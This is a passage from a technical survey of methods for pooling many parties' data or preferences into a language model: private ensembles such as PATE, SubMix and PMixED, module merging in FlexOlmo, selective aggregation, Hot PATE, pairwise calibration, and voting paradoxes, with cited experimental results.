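Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much accuracy is lost by dividing the data alone, with no noise or student model. They split 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories into between 3 and 16 parts, trained one model on each part and took an exact vote. The last column of the table counts a prediction as correct if the right category is among the top 100 guesses, which is a much easier target.

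| Models | Photographs per model | One model alone | Vote | Vote, 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 320,000 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 183,000 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 80,000 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% |

Dividing the photographs among just three models lowered accuracy by almost 17 points on the hard target and about 4 on the easy one. Voting improved on a single model by 3 to 8 points but never came close to making up for the lost data. In principle, many poor models with independent errors can reach a good answer by voting, but Wang and Feizi conclude that, in practice, each model has to be fairly accurate on its own.

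They also made the networks narrower as the number of models grew, to save computing. This could explain part of the drop, but its share seems small. With four models, each network was half the original width, and a network of that width trained on all the photographs still scored 50.7%, so narrowing accounts for about 2 of the 20 points lost.

Preferences aren't easy to predict, even though the choice is between two answers rather than 1,000 categories. Ryan and colleagues' personalised models were right only 57.8% of the time on PRISM, where guessing would give 50%. Party models usually start from a capable public language model, so they should depend less on their own data than networks trained from scratch on photographs. But the accuracy they inherit reflects what people in general prefer, and the vote depends on predicting where the parties differ.

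### Mixing private models with a public one

PATE adds noise to votes. For text, a developer can instead blend each private model's predictions with those of a public model that was not trained on the private data. A language model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the output already contains some randomness. Blending moves the private probabilities towards the public ones, which limits what any token can reveal.

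Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *Submix*, use agreement to decide how much to blend. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer divides the users among several parts at random, splits each part in half and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each half.
2. For each token, the system compares the two models within a part. If they agree, the prediction probably doesn't depend on any one user, and the private models can have a large weight. If they disagree, one of them may have memorised something, so the public model gets more weight.
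3. The system averages the predictions and the weights over all parts, blends in the public model and samples a token.
4. It charges each part for the privacy it lost. Once any part has used up its budget, the public model alone answers everything that follows.

Ginart and colleagues tested SubMix with GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they used in place of private text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Over 1,024 tokens, the public model scored 37.5, SubMix 26.9 and ordinary fine-tuning 20.0. SubMix kept about 61% of the improvement from fine-tuning, although they report nearly 75% in the paper's introduction.

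At the same nominal privacy level, PATE's Gaussian vote did no better than the public model, even for a single token. Neither did an ordinary subsample-and-aggregate average, or noise added during training. The test was hard for noisy votes because the small ensemble had few votes to outweigh the noise and had to choose among about 50,000 tokens. PATE is better suited to choosing between two finished answers.

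SubMix's privacy level is weaker than it looks, because its ε of 2 is a Rényi figure at order 2. The usual conversion with δ = 10⁻⁵ would make that an ordinary ε of 13.5. The guarantee is also not standard differential privacy, because when the privacy budget runs out depends on the private data. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, criticise SubMix for this and propose PMixED, which fixes the number of tokens in advance.

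#### Why PMixED fades

PMixED trains each private model on a separate part of the data. For every token, it selects a few of these models at random and blends each one's prediction with the public model's, giving the private model the largest weight that keeps the blend within a set distance of the public prediction. It then averages the blends and samples a token. In the main experiment, each of the 80 private models had a 3% chance of selection, so an average of 2.4 contributed to each token, and about 9% of tokens came from the public model alone.

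On WikiText-103, with ε = 8 for 1,024 tokens, PMixED reached a perplexity of 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for ordinary fine-tuning. It kept about half of fine-tuning's improvement over the public model and did slightly better than a model trained with added noise.

The method's weakness is that all the tokens share one privacy budget. Leaving aside the random selection of models, the distance it allows between a blend and the public model is approximately

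N · R / (4T)

where N is the number of private models, R is the total Rényi budget and T is the number of tokens, as long as the result is small. Serving ten times as many tokens cuts the allowed distance to a tenth. For small weights, the distance grows with the square of a private model's weight, so serving a hundred times as many tokens cuts that weight to about a tenth. Flemings and colleagues describe the loss as marginal when T rises from 1,024 to 8,192. But perplexity rose by 1.6, which is about a quarter of what PMixED had gained, and 8,192 tokens is only about 6,000 English words.

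The more people use a shared assistant built this way, the less the parties' preferences count and the more it behaves like the public model. PMixED limits each party's influence if all of that party's data train one model. At ε = 8, though, the general limit on what a party can gain by lying is 99.9% of its rating scale, which is almost no protection.

*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) wastes less of the privacy budget by counting the actual privacy loss from each token. It also screens out the tokens on which the private and public models differ most and uses the public model's output for those. This reduces privacy loss, but when pooling preferences, those tokens may be where the parties want something different from the public model.

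#### Averaging probabilities or requiring agreement

The way these systems combine probabilities also reduces quality somewhat. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that averaging probabilities token by token only approximates an average over whole answers. They illustrate the general problem with a different rule, which multiplies probabilities. They gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for endings that suited both. Multiplying the probabilities at each token gave too much weight to bland endings such as "a great guy", because each next word was plausible. Scoring whole sentences favoured "Carl Sagan".

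On the text-generation tasks tested, combining the models' probabilities with rules that require agreement, such as multiplication, worked better than averaging them. But multiplication would be dangerous in a system meant to limit each party's influence, because a party whose model gives an answer zero probability can veto it, however many others want it. With 250 models, averaging limits each one to 1/250 of the total probability.

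SubMix and PMixED also have to sample from the full list of tokens, because sampling from only the most likely ones could leak more private information. Ginart and colleagues note that sampling from the full list tends to produce incoherent text.

### Noise that depends on disagreement

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani avoid PMixED's decline by using a different definition of privacy. Probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy assumes the real training set was drawn at random from a known list, and limits how much an observer can learn about which set was drawn. If every set on the list would have led to the same output, the output reveals nothing about which one was used and needs no noise.

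The researchers made 128 training sets from 2,064 records, nearly all of them WikiText-103 articles, and put each record in exactly 64 sets. They trained a small adapter for GPT-2-small on each set and secretly chose one of the 128 resulting models as the real model. For every token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and each of the 128 models votes for one. The system adds noise to the real model's vote, using more noise when the models disagree more, and releases the candidate with the highest score.

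All 128 models agreed on about 83% of tokens when each picked its most likely candidate. For each method, the table shows how much of its ensemble's improvement over the public model remained after adding privacy protection. One PMixed column uses a strict conversion of PMixed's privacy budget, and the other uses a generous one.

| Tokens served | PAC method | PMixED, strict | PMixED, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
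| 100 | 98.4% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 8.9% | 19.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 0.9% | 3.0% |

At a million tokens, PMixED answered from the public model alone 85% to 98% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to PMixED, because the small collection limited it to 32 models instead of the 80 in its own paper, and the best setting found was always that maximum.

The 98% figure also excludes the loss from training each model on only half the articles. Compared with a single model trained on all of them, the PAC method kept 74% of the improvement over the public model when it always chose the most likely token and 84% when it sampled. When always choosing the most likely token, the public model predicted 38.2% of tokens correctly and the fully trained model 43.9%. Halving the data lowered the PAC method's accuracy by 1.1 points, and the noise lowered it by another 0.4, which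 is within the margin of error.

#### Why the noise was nearly free

When the models disagreed on a token, the strictest setting made the choice among their candidates almost random. Accuracy hardly changed, because in 70% of those cases no model had voted for the correct token. In the other 30%, the most popular token was correct only 52% of the time, so overriding it helped about as often as it hurt.

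When parties disagree about which answer is better, the vote is supposed to find the majority's choice. A method that picks almost at random whenever the models disagree would lose that information. The loss would matter less if the majority's choice were just a guess that is right half the time.

#### What it doesn't protect

The PAC guarantee averages over the random choice of training set, and it doesn't limit what a party can do by changing its data. Each record helps train 64 of the 128 models. If a party could make all 64 vote for the same token, it could turn a unanimous vote into an even split. The noisy vote would then release the party's token about half the time, if the public model had listed it as a candidate. By contrast, with 250 separate models and noise of 40 votes, one party can change the probability of an answer by at most 1.4 percentage points.

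An experiment with planted text produced almost exactly this result, showing that hiding who supplied a text doesn't keep the text out of the answers. The researchers forced the models whose training sets contained a test string to vote for its secret token. At a strict setting, an observer could no longer tell whether the real model's training set had contained the string, but the system released the token about half the time either way. When the researchers didn't force the votes, the models never learned the token well enough to vote for it, even when the string appeared thousands of times in the training data. A real party might therefore struggle to get a model this small to vote for planted text.

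All of these studies of private text generation use GPT-2, a 2019 model. A current public model would already predict Wikipedia far better, so private data might add less. The results are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how much capability a modern system would lose.

### Merging modules instead of counting votes

Data owners who want to combine their models' capabilities without sharing data may do better to merge the models than to have them vote. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a merged system of this kind. It is a *mixture of experts*, a language model in which each layer contains several alternative modules and a router chooses which ones process each token.

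Every data owner starts with the same public model and adds a module. The owner freezes the public model and trains the module and its part of the router on the owner's data. Because every module is trained to work with the same public model, the developer can put them all into one model without training on the combined data. Leaving out this coordination lowered the average score of a four-module version from 46.7 to 38.8.

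The full system combined a public module with seven others, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| Mathematics module's model alone | 41.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 |
| Best earlier merging method | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
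| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a 41% improvement over the public model, but these averages give 24%. In a smaller test with four modules, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data scored 46.3 with the same computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore did not lower the score at equal computing, but FlexOlmo scored about 4 points below the model that could use all the data in full.

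*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies this approach to the later stages of training, after a model has learned general language. According to a summary on the website labindex, its merged model averaged 49.1 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for a single model given the same kind of later training and 50.5 for full retraining. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces the full modules with small adapters attached to the public one. That would matter for a system with many parties, because 250 of FlexOlmo's modules, at about 4 billion parameters each, would add more than a trillion parameters. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that Danish Foundation Models, which develops open models for Danish, has built its own architecture on FlexOlmo.

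#### Does merging limit a module's influence?

It doesn't. In each layer, FlexOlmo computes

output = Σ w_i(x) · M_i(x)

where x represents the current token, M_i(x) is the output of module i, w_i(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers the few modules the router selects. The router turns its scores into weights between 0 and 1. But each owner trains its own part of the router, so an owner can inflate its scores until its module takes nearly all the weight on the tokens it cares about. Nothing limits the size of M_i(x) either. Shi and colleagues offer an optional step that retunes the router on public text, which might correct inflated scores but leaves the modules unchanged.

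The later version that labindex describes also averages the parts of the model that the owners changed in common. Averaging does not by itself limit how much one contributor can shift the result, as in the example of the evaluator who reported 0 instead of 3.

Even with honest owners, a router, unlike a vote, favours the modules whose data most resemble the prompt. This is sensible for expertise, because mathematics questions go to the module that learned mathematics. But if 250 organisations disagree about how blunt an assistant should be, the router would still favour those with the most similar data, whatever the majority wants.

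FlexOlmo makes it easy to remove a party. Deleting the news module lowered the score for writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. A developer can also measure a module's influence by comparing the system's answers with and without it. This comparison shows the module's effect on the questions the developer tried, but not the largest effect it could have.

The modules can also leak data. Shi and colleagues tried to recover 10,000 mathematics documents from their openings. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents nearly word for word, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone and 0.1% for the public model, which hadn't seen them. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to add differential privacy when training their modules. This would protect individual documents but wouldn't limit a dishonest owner.

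### What many models cost to run

Training many models doesn't have to take much more computation than training one. If 250 models each see 1/250 of the data, together they process the same number of examples as a single model would. Training all 16 of Wang and Feizi's narrower networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model.

Using the models takes more computing than using a single model, because every one of them has to process each input. The 16 networks took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 photographs, while the single model took 14. SubMix needed about eight times the computing of one model to be useful, and a three-module FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

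An ensemble runs much faster when its models are adapters on one shared base model. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani ran 128 adapters in a single batch at 30 milliseconds per token. This was five times as long as one model took, but about 25 times faster than running the adapters one after another. Voting and adding noise took less than 1% of the 30 milliseconds. Without a shared base model, the delay can be severe, as with the 500 tool-calling models that needed 150 seconds for one response.

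Linear party models need even less computation. The developer runs the frozen language model once on each answer, then multiplies the resulting 4,096 features by each party's weights. For 250 parties, that takes about a million multiplications, compared with the billions that a large language model needs for one token.

In PATE, the models vote only until the student's training questions have labels, which takes 250,000 votes for 1,000 questions and 250 models. SubMix, PMixED and the PAC method run their ensembles for as long as people use the system. Flemings and colleagues, and Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, suggest moving towards a PATE-like arrangement as future work.

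### Choosing the number of party models

The best number of models varied across experiments. Papernot and colleagues found that more models gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy on Glyph, as long as each had enough data to learn from. Ginart and colleagues got their best results with about 16 parts. In the comparison with the PAC method, the best settings found for PMixED always used 32 models rather than 8, even though the 32 were less accurate without privacy protection.

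Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number as

total training examples / examples one model needs for the accuracy you want

To find the second figure, a developer trains single models on small samples of different sizes, which takes much less compute than building several complete ensembles. If each of PRISM's 1,500 participants had supplied the median of 19 comparisons, the total would be 28,500. A model of one simulated user needed 500 or more comparisons. If each model in the ensemble needed as many, this rule would allow at most 57 models, each trained on comparisons from about 26 people.

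A noisy vote can work with much weaker models than that. Independent errors multiply the average margin by 2p − 1, where p is the chance that each model votes correctly. If all the parties agree, 57 perfect models would give a margin of 57 votes, while 1,500 separate models that were right 57.8% of the time, as on PRISM, would give an average margin of 234.

Putting two like-minded parties in each block halves the number of votes. By the same formula, this helps only if the extra data more than double the models' lead over guessing, for example from 55% correct to more than 60%. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, doubling the data per person raised accuracy only from 81% to 83%, so merging parties there would make the vote worse. In an exact vote, the only randomness comes from the models' own errors, so the lead would have to grow by a factor of only about 1.4, for example from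 55% correct to just over 57%.

These calculations depend on the models' errors being independent, but models built on the same public model may make the same errors. The earlier test was whether each party's model predicts that party's choices better than another party's model does. If the models fail it, either the parties need to supply more comparisons or the developer needs to group similar parties and accept fewer votes.

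As with other settings, the developer should choose the number without using the parties' own comparisons. PMixED's privacy guarantee depends on this too.

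## Questions on which the parties disagree

PATE treats disagreement among the party models as a sign of error. This makes sense for images. If 250 models split over a handwritten digit, the digit is probably smudged, and the student model loses little by skipping it. But if 250 organisations split 130 to 120 over how blunt an assistant should be, they may want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) reports that standard reward models fail to account for divergence between annotators, and that response style is one of the features that divide them.

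An even split can come from error, because inaccurate party models shrink the margin. To tell error from real disagreement, a developer can ask the parties themselves a sample of the close questions. If their answers split as evenly as their models' votes, the disagreement is real.

### What the consensus threshold removes

Under Papernot and colleagues' settings for handwritten digits (T = 200 and σ1 = 150), question P, which split 230 to 20, passes the Confident aggregator's threshold check about 58% of the time, while question Q, which split 130 to 120, passes about 32% of the time.

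Suppose the developer puts 1,000 questions like P and 1,000 like Q to the vote. The student receives about 580 labels for the questions like P, almost all for the majority's answer. It receives about 320 for the questions like Q, split roughly 182 to 138 because the noisy vote picks the less popular answer 43% of the time. The student therefore learns least about the disputed questions. Its behaviour on them depends mainly on its public training, so whoever trained the public model in effect decides how the student answers them.

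The Interactive aggregator can reinforce that default. Suppose the student is already 90% sure of the answer that 120 organisations prefer on Q. The other answer has 130 votes, 105 more than the 25 the student predicted. With the same T and σ1, the noisy difference falls below the threshold about 74% of the time. When it does, and if the developer counts 90% as confident enough, the student's own answer becomes its training label, even though 130 of the 250 organisations voted against it.

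The digit settings are too noisy for a developer to make use of the refusals, for instance by training the student to present both sides whenever the aggregator declined to answer. With equal numbers of questions like P and Q, 38% of the refusals would concern questions like P, on which 92% of the parties agree. Setting T to 180 and σ1 to 40 would cut that share to 11%, but would make the privacy loss from each check 14 times as large.

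### Abstaining on purpose

*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) argues that a system should sometimes decline to rank two options. Its method sorts options into tiers and compares only options in different tiers. The developer sets a limit τ, below one half, and the method guarantees that no comparison overrules more than that share of the people consulted. With τ at 20%, the method would rank the two answers on P, where 8% of the 250 organisations dissent, but leave the two on Q in the same tier, because ranking them would overrule 48%.

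To build the tiers, the algorithm draws an arrow from option i to option j whenever more than a share τ of people rate i at least as highly as j. Two options go into the same tier if following arrows leads from each to the other. This gives as many comparisons as the limit allows.

On a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, requiring unanimity allowed no comparisons. A complete ranking appeared only at τ = 48%, so an ordinary ranking would have concealed how contested the data was. To test the tiers' stability, Kadekodi and colleagues dropped or flipped 10% of the individual preferences in five datasets, 100 times each, and never reversed a comparison between tiers. With one standard method, the same changes reversed up to 46% of the comparisons on one dataset. However, this measure counts only reversals, and a party that can't reverse a comparison may still be able to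 remove it.

They also tested whether such labels train better models. In the DICES dataset, 123 people judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were toxic. The researchers combined the labels of five people, trained a small language model on the result and compared its predictions with the judgments of the other 118. The model's error rate was 40% or less for about 60% of those people with the selective labels, and for about 20% with majority-vote labels. This improvement may not come from abstaining, because tiers can also record several degrees of toxicity, whereas a majority vote gives only yes or no. Kadekodi and colleagues mention this limitation of majority labels.

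When many preferences are missing, the method may put everything in one tier, because the missing answers could overturn any comparison. Models that predict each party's preferences avoid this because they can supply a vote on every question, but the guarantee then covers the predicted preferences rather than the parties' actual ones.

The main argument against abstaining is that a deployed assistant still has to respond. A ranking can leave two law schools tied, but a student model asked about Q has to pick one or refuse. A threshold of 200 also lets 51 organisations block an answer that 199 want, which favours whichever side already likes the public model's default. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but warn that too many refusals make a system less useful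 and that answers that seem neutral can have a hidden slant.

Abstaining therefore works best when the developer also decides what the student should do on the questions the parties couldn't settle. For example, the student could ask the user which kind of answer they want. If the developer drops those questions from the training data, as PATE does, nobody has openly decided how the student should handle them.

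### Unequal errors

Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, showed that PATE can make a student less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, trace part of the gap to the *flipping probability*, the chance that the noisy vote releases a different answer from the exact vote. They compare a student trained on noisy labels with one trained on exact labels, and prove that the average distance between the two students' parameters is at most

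constant / (m·λ) × Σ (flipping probability of x) × (the most that x can pull on the student)

The sum covers the m training questions x, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the student's parameters small. The proof assumes a simple type of student, but the experiments also used neural networks. In this sum, one question like Q counts for as much as about 4,000 questions like P, if they would otherwise influence the student equally. A group whose cases are often near the boundary between two answers will therefore receive more wrong labels.

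Tran and Fioretto tested this on four sets of records, including census and credit-card data, and on photographs of faces. On the credit-card data, a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between groups but lowered accuracy. Using more models also helps, because noise is then less likely to change the result. If the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 50 votes, their formula gives a 24% chance of flipping a unanimous vote of 50 models, and under 2% for 150 models.

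Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022) warn in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* that people often wrongly blame unbalanced data when some groups lose out more than others. But a group's size can still matter. Tran and Fioretto cite a proof that when the data contain many rare cases, no private learning method can be highly accurate for minority groups.

These results need care when applied to preferences, because the groups in the experiments are people whom the classifier judges, not parties that train the models. The measure of unfairness also uses the exact vote as its baseline, so it counts harm to a group from noise but not from being outvoted. On P, the 20 dissenting organisations would lose every exact vote, and the measured unfairness would be zero.

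The limit on influence also restricts minorities. Suppose five of the 250 organisations represent deaf users, and the vote concerns how the assistant should describe sounds. With noise of 40 votes on each count, five organisations acting together can change an answer's chance of winning by at most 7 percentage points. The same limit applies whether the five have a special stake in the question or are trying to rig the vote. To give organisations with a special stake more say, a developer must give them more weight on such questions in advance, which reduces each one's privacy.

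### Five ways to combine raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how the treatment of disagreement changes a language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity. The 1,761 pairs of prompts and answers had about three raters each on average, and the raters disagreed about 85% of the pairs. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

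| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average of the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The last method is the closest to a strict consensus threshold, and it changed the models least, perhaps partly because the raters agreed completely on only about 260 answers, which left little data. The amount of data is less likely to explain why averaging did better than using one rater, because both methods keep one rating for each answer. But an average of three ratings is also more reliable than one when the raters are all trying to judge the same thing, so the result doesn't prove that their disagreement reflected different values.

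The experiment also had an agreed goal, which was to lower toxicity as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 of the scored answers and agreed with 85% of the scores, according to the study's extended version (2025). Nobody measured whether the models represented minority raters better. The finding that more information about disagreement makes training more effective is useful, but a developer can't use it to decide what an assistant should do when two groups want opposite things.

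Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a smaller difference than the 0.084 between majority voting and keeping every rating. Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One party model for women and one for men would therefore hide much of the disagreement within each group.

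### Letting several good answers survive

Disagreement can also arise when the parties want much the same thing. A language model asked to greet a user might open in any of five equally good ways. If each of 250 party models picks one at random, each opening gets about 50 votes, and none comes near a threshold of 200. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) aims to fix this. Existing versions of PATE, which the paper calls "cold", split the vote in this way whenever many answers are acceptable.

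Their solution is to give all the models the same random numbers. For each token j, the system draws one number u_j from an exponential distribution, which has a mean of 1 and favours small values. Each model then votes for the token with the largest value of

(the model's probability for token j) / u_j

Suppose there are three possible openings, and the shared draws are 0.9 for "Hello", 0.4 for "Hi" and 1.5 for "Welcome".

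| Model | Probabilities for Hello, Hi, Welcome | Divided by the draws | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.56, 0.75, 0.13 | Hi |
| Second | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.33, 1.00, 0.20 | Hi |
| Third | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.89, 0.25, 0.07 | Hello |

Each model still picks each opening with its own probability, but the models now tend to pick the same opening at the same time. The first two models would agree 33% of the time if they chose independently, and 67% of the time with shared draws. Models with identical probabilities always agree. In the example of five equally good openings, all 250 models would vote together, and each opening would win a fifth of the time.

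This keeps the same privacy guarantee without extra noise, because once the system has fixed the random numbers, changing one party's data can still change only that party's vote.

#### The experiments

Cohen and colleagues first tried to generate new instructions resembling those in a collection of about 10,000. They used 512 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each prompted with ten instructions. When a token needed votes from half the copies, a wide range of tokens could still pass if the copies shared their random draws. When each copy chose independently, only one token could pass at the start of an instruction, and after a partly written question no token passed once the threshold rose above 17% of the copies.

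The second task used 10,000 prompts about an imaginary planet where some numbers are edible. Each prompt listed the same 100 edible numbers and one private number of its own, then asked for an example. With shared draws, 20% of the votes went to numbers that had at least 2,000 votes. With independent choices, the threshold had to drop to 250 votes to reach the same 20%.

The researchers used a vote threshold as a proxy for privacy loss in these comparisons. They also gave every model either a random share of one dataset or the same list of numbers, so the tests show how the method preserves variety among like-minded models but not how it would treat parties with opposed views.

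#### Answers with few supporters

Hot PATE preserves variety within each party's preferences better than differences between parties. Suppose each of 250 organisations wants a certain answer 8% of the time. With shared draws and identical probabilities, the answer gets all 250 votes in 8% of the draws and can win. If instead 20 organisations want that answer every time and the other 230 never want it, its average support is still 8%, but it gets only 20 votes in every draw. With a threshold of 50, the system will never release it.

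Cohen and colleagues deliberately filter out text that only a few models support, because it may reveal private data. For differential privacy, they guarantee that an answer survives if at least 4·ln(1/δ)/ε models support it. With δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 46 models at ε = 1 and 460 at ε = 0.1. With 250 parties, even an answer they all support is not guaranteed to survive at ε = 0.1. These values of ε cover only one token.

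When the parties may disagree, Cohen and colleagues recommend choosing at random among the answers above the threshold, in proportion to their votes. With a threshold of 50 and no noise, the system would give question Q's two answers 52% and 48% of the time. For P, it would give the majority's answer 92% of the time and no answer the other 8%, which was the minority's share. The system could then try again with new draws or fall back on a public model, but the minority would lose its share either way.

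### Drawing from a calibrated set of models

Halpern and colleagues' method, *pairwise calibration*, preserves the minority's share. The developer trains and weights a small set of reward models so that, for any two answers, the combined weight of the models that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model. The system can answer a user by drawing one of these language models at random according to the weights, so the losing answer would appear 8% of the time on P and 48% on Q.

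This gives the same odds as drawing one party by lot, but with far fewer models. The number of models needed for an average squared error of ε (here a measure of calibration, not privacy) grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues build a set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the share of people who chose each answer, train each later model on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each addition.

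The tests used sets of up to eight models on four datasets, three with human judgments and one with simulated ones. In many cases, two to four models were enough to match the recorded shares better than any single reward model that always picks a winner could. On a question like Q, such a single model has a squared error of at least 0.23, even if it always picks the majority's choice.

The method doesn't record who made each judgment, which causes an ambiguity. Three reward models can match P and Q exactly if they have these weights:

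- 52% for a model that sides with the majority on both questions
- 40% for one that sides with the majority on P only
- 8% for one that sides with the minority on both

But weights of 44%, 48% and 8% fit equally well if the last model votes with the minority on P and the majority on Q. The vote shares alone can't show which combination of views the 20 dissenters on P hold, so the system might draw a model whose views no party shares. A developer with a separate model for each party can avoid this by checking how each model votes on both questions.

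Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove "outlier" reward models, which disagree with the population much more often than the best possible model does. They present this as protection against extreme views, but it can also remove a model that represents a consistent minority. Suppose the same 20 of 250 organisations dissent on every question. The majority's reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen organisation 8% of the time, and the minority's does so 92% of the time, or 11.5 times as often. A cut-off of 11 times would remove the minority's model, and the error would still be within the limit that the researchers prove.

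Pairwise calibration doesn't cap any party's influence or protect its privacy. A party that exaggerates can change the reward models, just as it can in ordinary pooled training. The developer should draw one model for a whole conversation, because drawing a new one for each reply could give the user contradictory advice.

### When majorities contradict one another

Voting on each question separately can produce contradictions even if every party is consistent. Suppose a user asks how to stop taking sleeping pills, and three parties vote on three linked questions. They all agree that the assistant should refuse this request if and only if it asks for medical advice and the assistant refuses all such requests.

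| Party | Is this a request for medical advice? | Should the assistant refuse all medical advice? | Should it refuse this request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers can contradict each other even when each party's answers are consistent. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that if parties may hold any consistent set of views, no rule that treats all parties alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent result.

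The released answers can contradict one another even when the margins are wide. If 250 organisations hold these three sets of views in groups of 84, 83 and 83, the majority on each question has 166 or 167 votes. With noise of 40 votes on each count, the released answers contradict one another about 81% of the time.

An exact threshold above two thirds would prevent three released answers from contradicting one another, because if fewer than a third of the parties reject each answer, at least one party must accept all three. With 250 organisations, the threshold would be 167 votes, which would release the first two answers and withhold the third, which has 166. But a student trained on the first two could still infer that it should refuse the request, although 166 of the organisations want it to help.

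Combining preferences among three answers to a single prompt can fail in a similar way. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) explains that any problem of combining preferences can be restated as one of combining judgments. Suppose one party ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In an earlier example, one organisation's lie created such a cycle, but here every party is honest. Selective aggregation puts all three answers in the same tier.

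### What a student does with a contradiction

A student that gives each answer a score can't reproduce a cycle, because scores always put the answers in some order. If the student is trained on one label for each of the three contests, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when all three scores are equal. Small differences left over from public training can then determine which answer scores highest, so the cycle is resolved in a way the parties didn't choose.

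The developer can choose the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents training objectives that lead a model to follow particular rules, including the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that overrules the fewest votes. When majority preferences form a perfectly symmetrical cycle, even these rules end in a tie.

Linked questions are different because they are separate prompts, and a high score on one doesn't limit the scores on another. So the student may learn all three contradictory answers about the sleeping pills. It might help a user who asks directly but refuse one who first asks whether this is medical advice and whether the assistant gives medical advice.

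To find out whether training has resolved a contradiction or only hidden it, a developer can run the following test:

1. Write sets of linked questions, and sets of three answers to one prompt, without using the parties' data. Put them all to the vote and mark the sets whose released labels contradict one another. If the votes are noisy, this uses some of the privacy budget.
2. Train the student and measure its error on the marked sets. On a cycle, it can match at most two of the three labels, and its average training loss can't fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing at random.
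3. Put the linked questions to the student in separate conversations, then one after another in every order. If its answers depend on the order, the contradiction is still there.
4. Where the student is consistent, note which label it abandoned. Train it again from a different public model and with the labels in a different order.

If the student drops a different label the second time, the starting model or the order of training determined which label it dropped. The developer can then show the parties the contradiction and ask them to vote on complete, consistent sets of answers. With three or more sets, however, parties may again have a reason to misreport their preferences.
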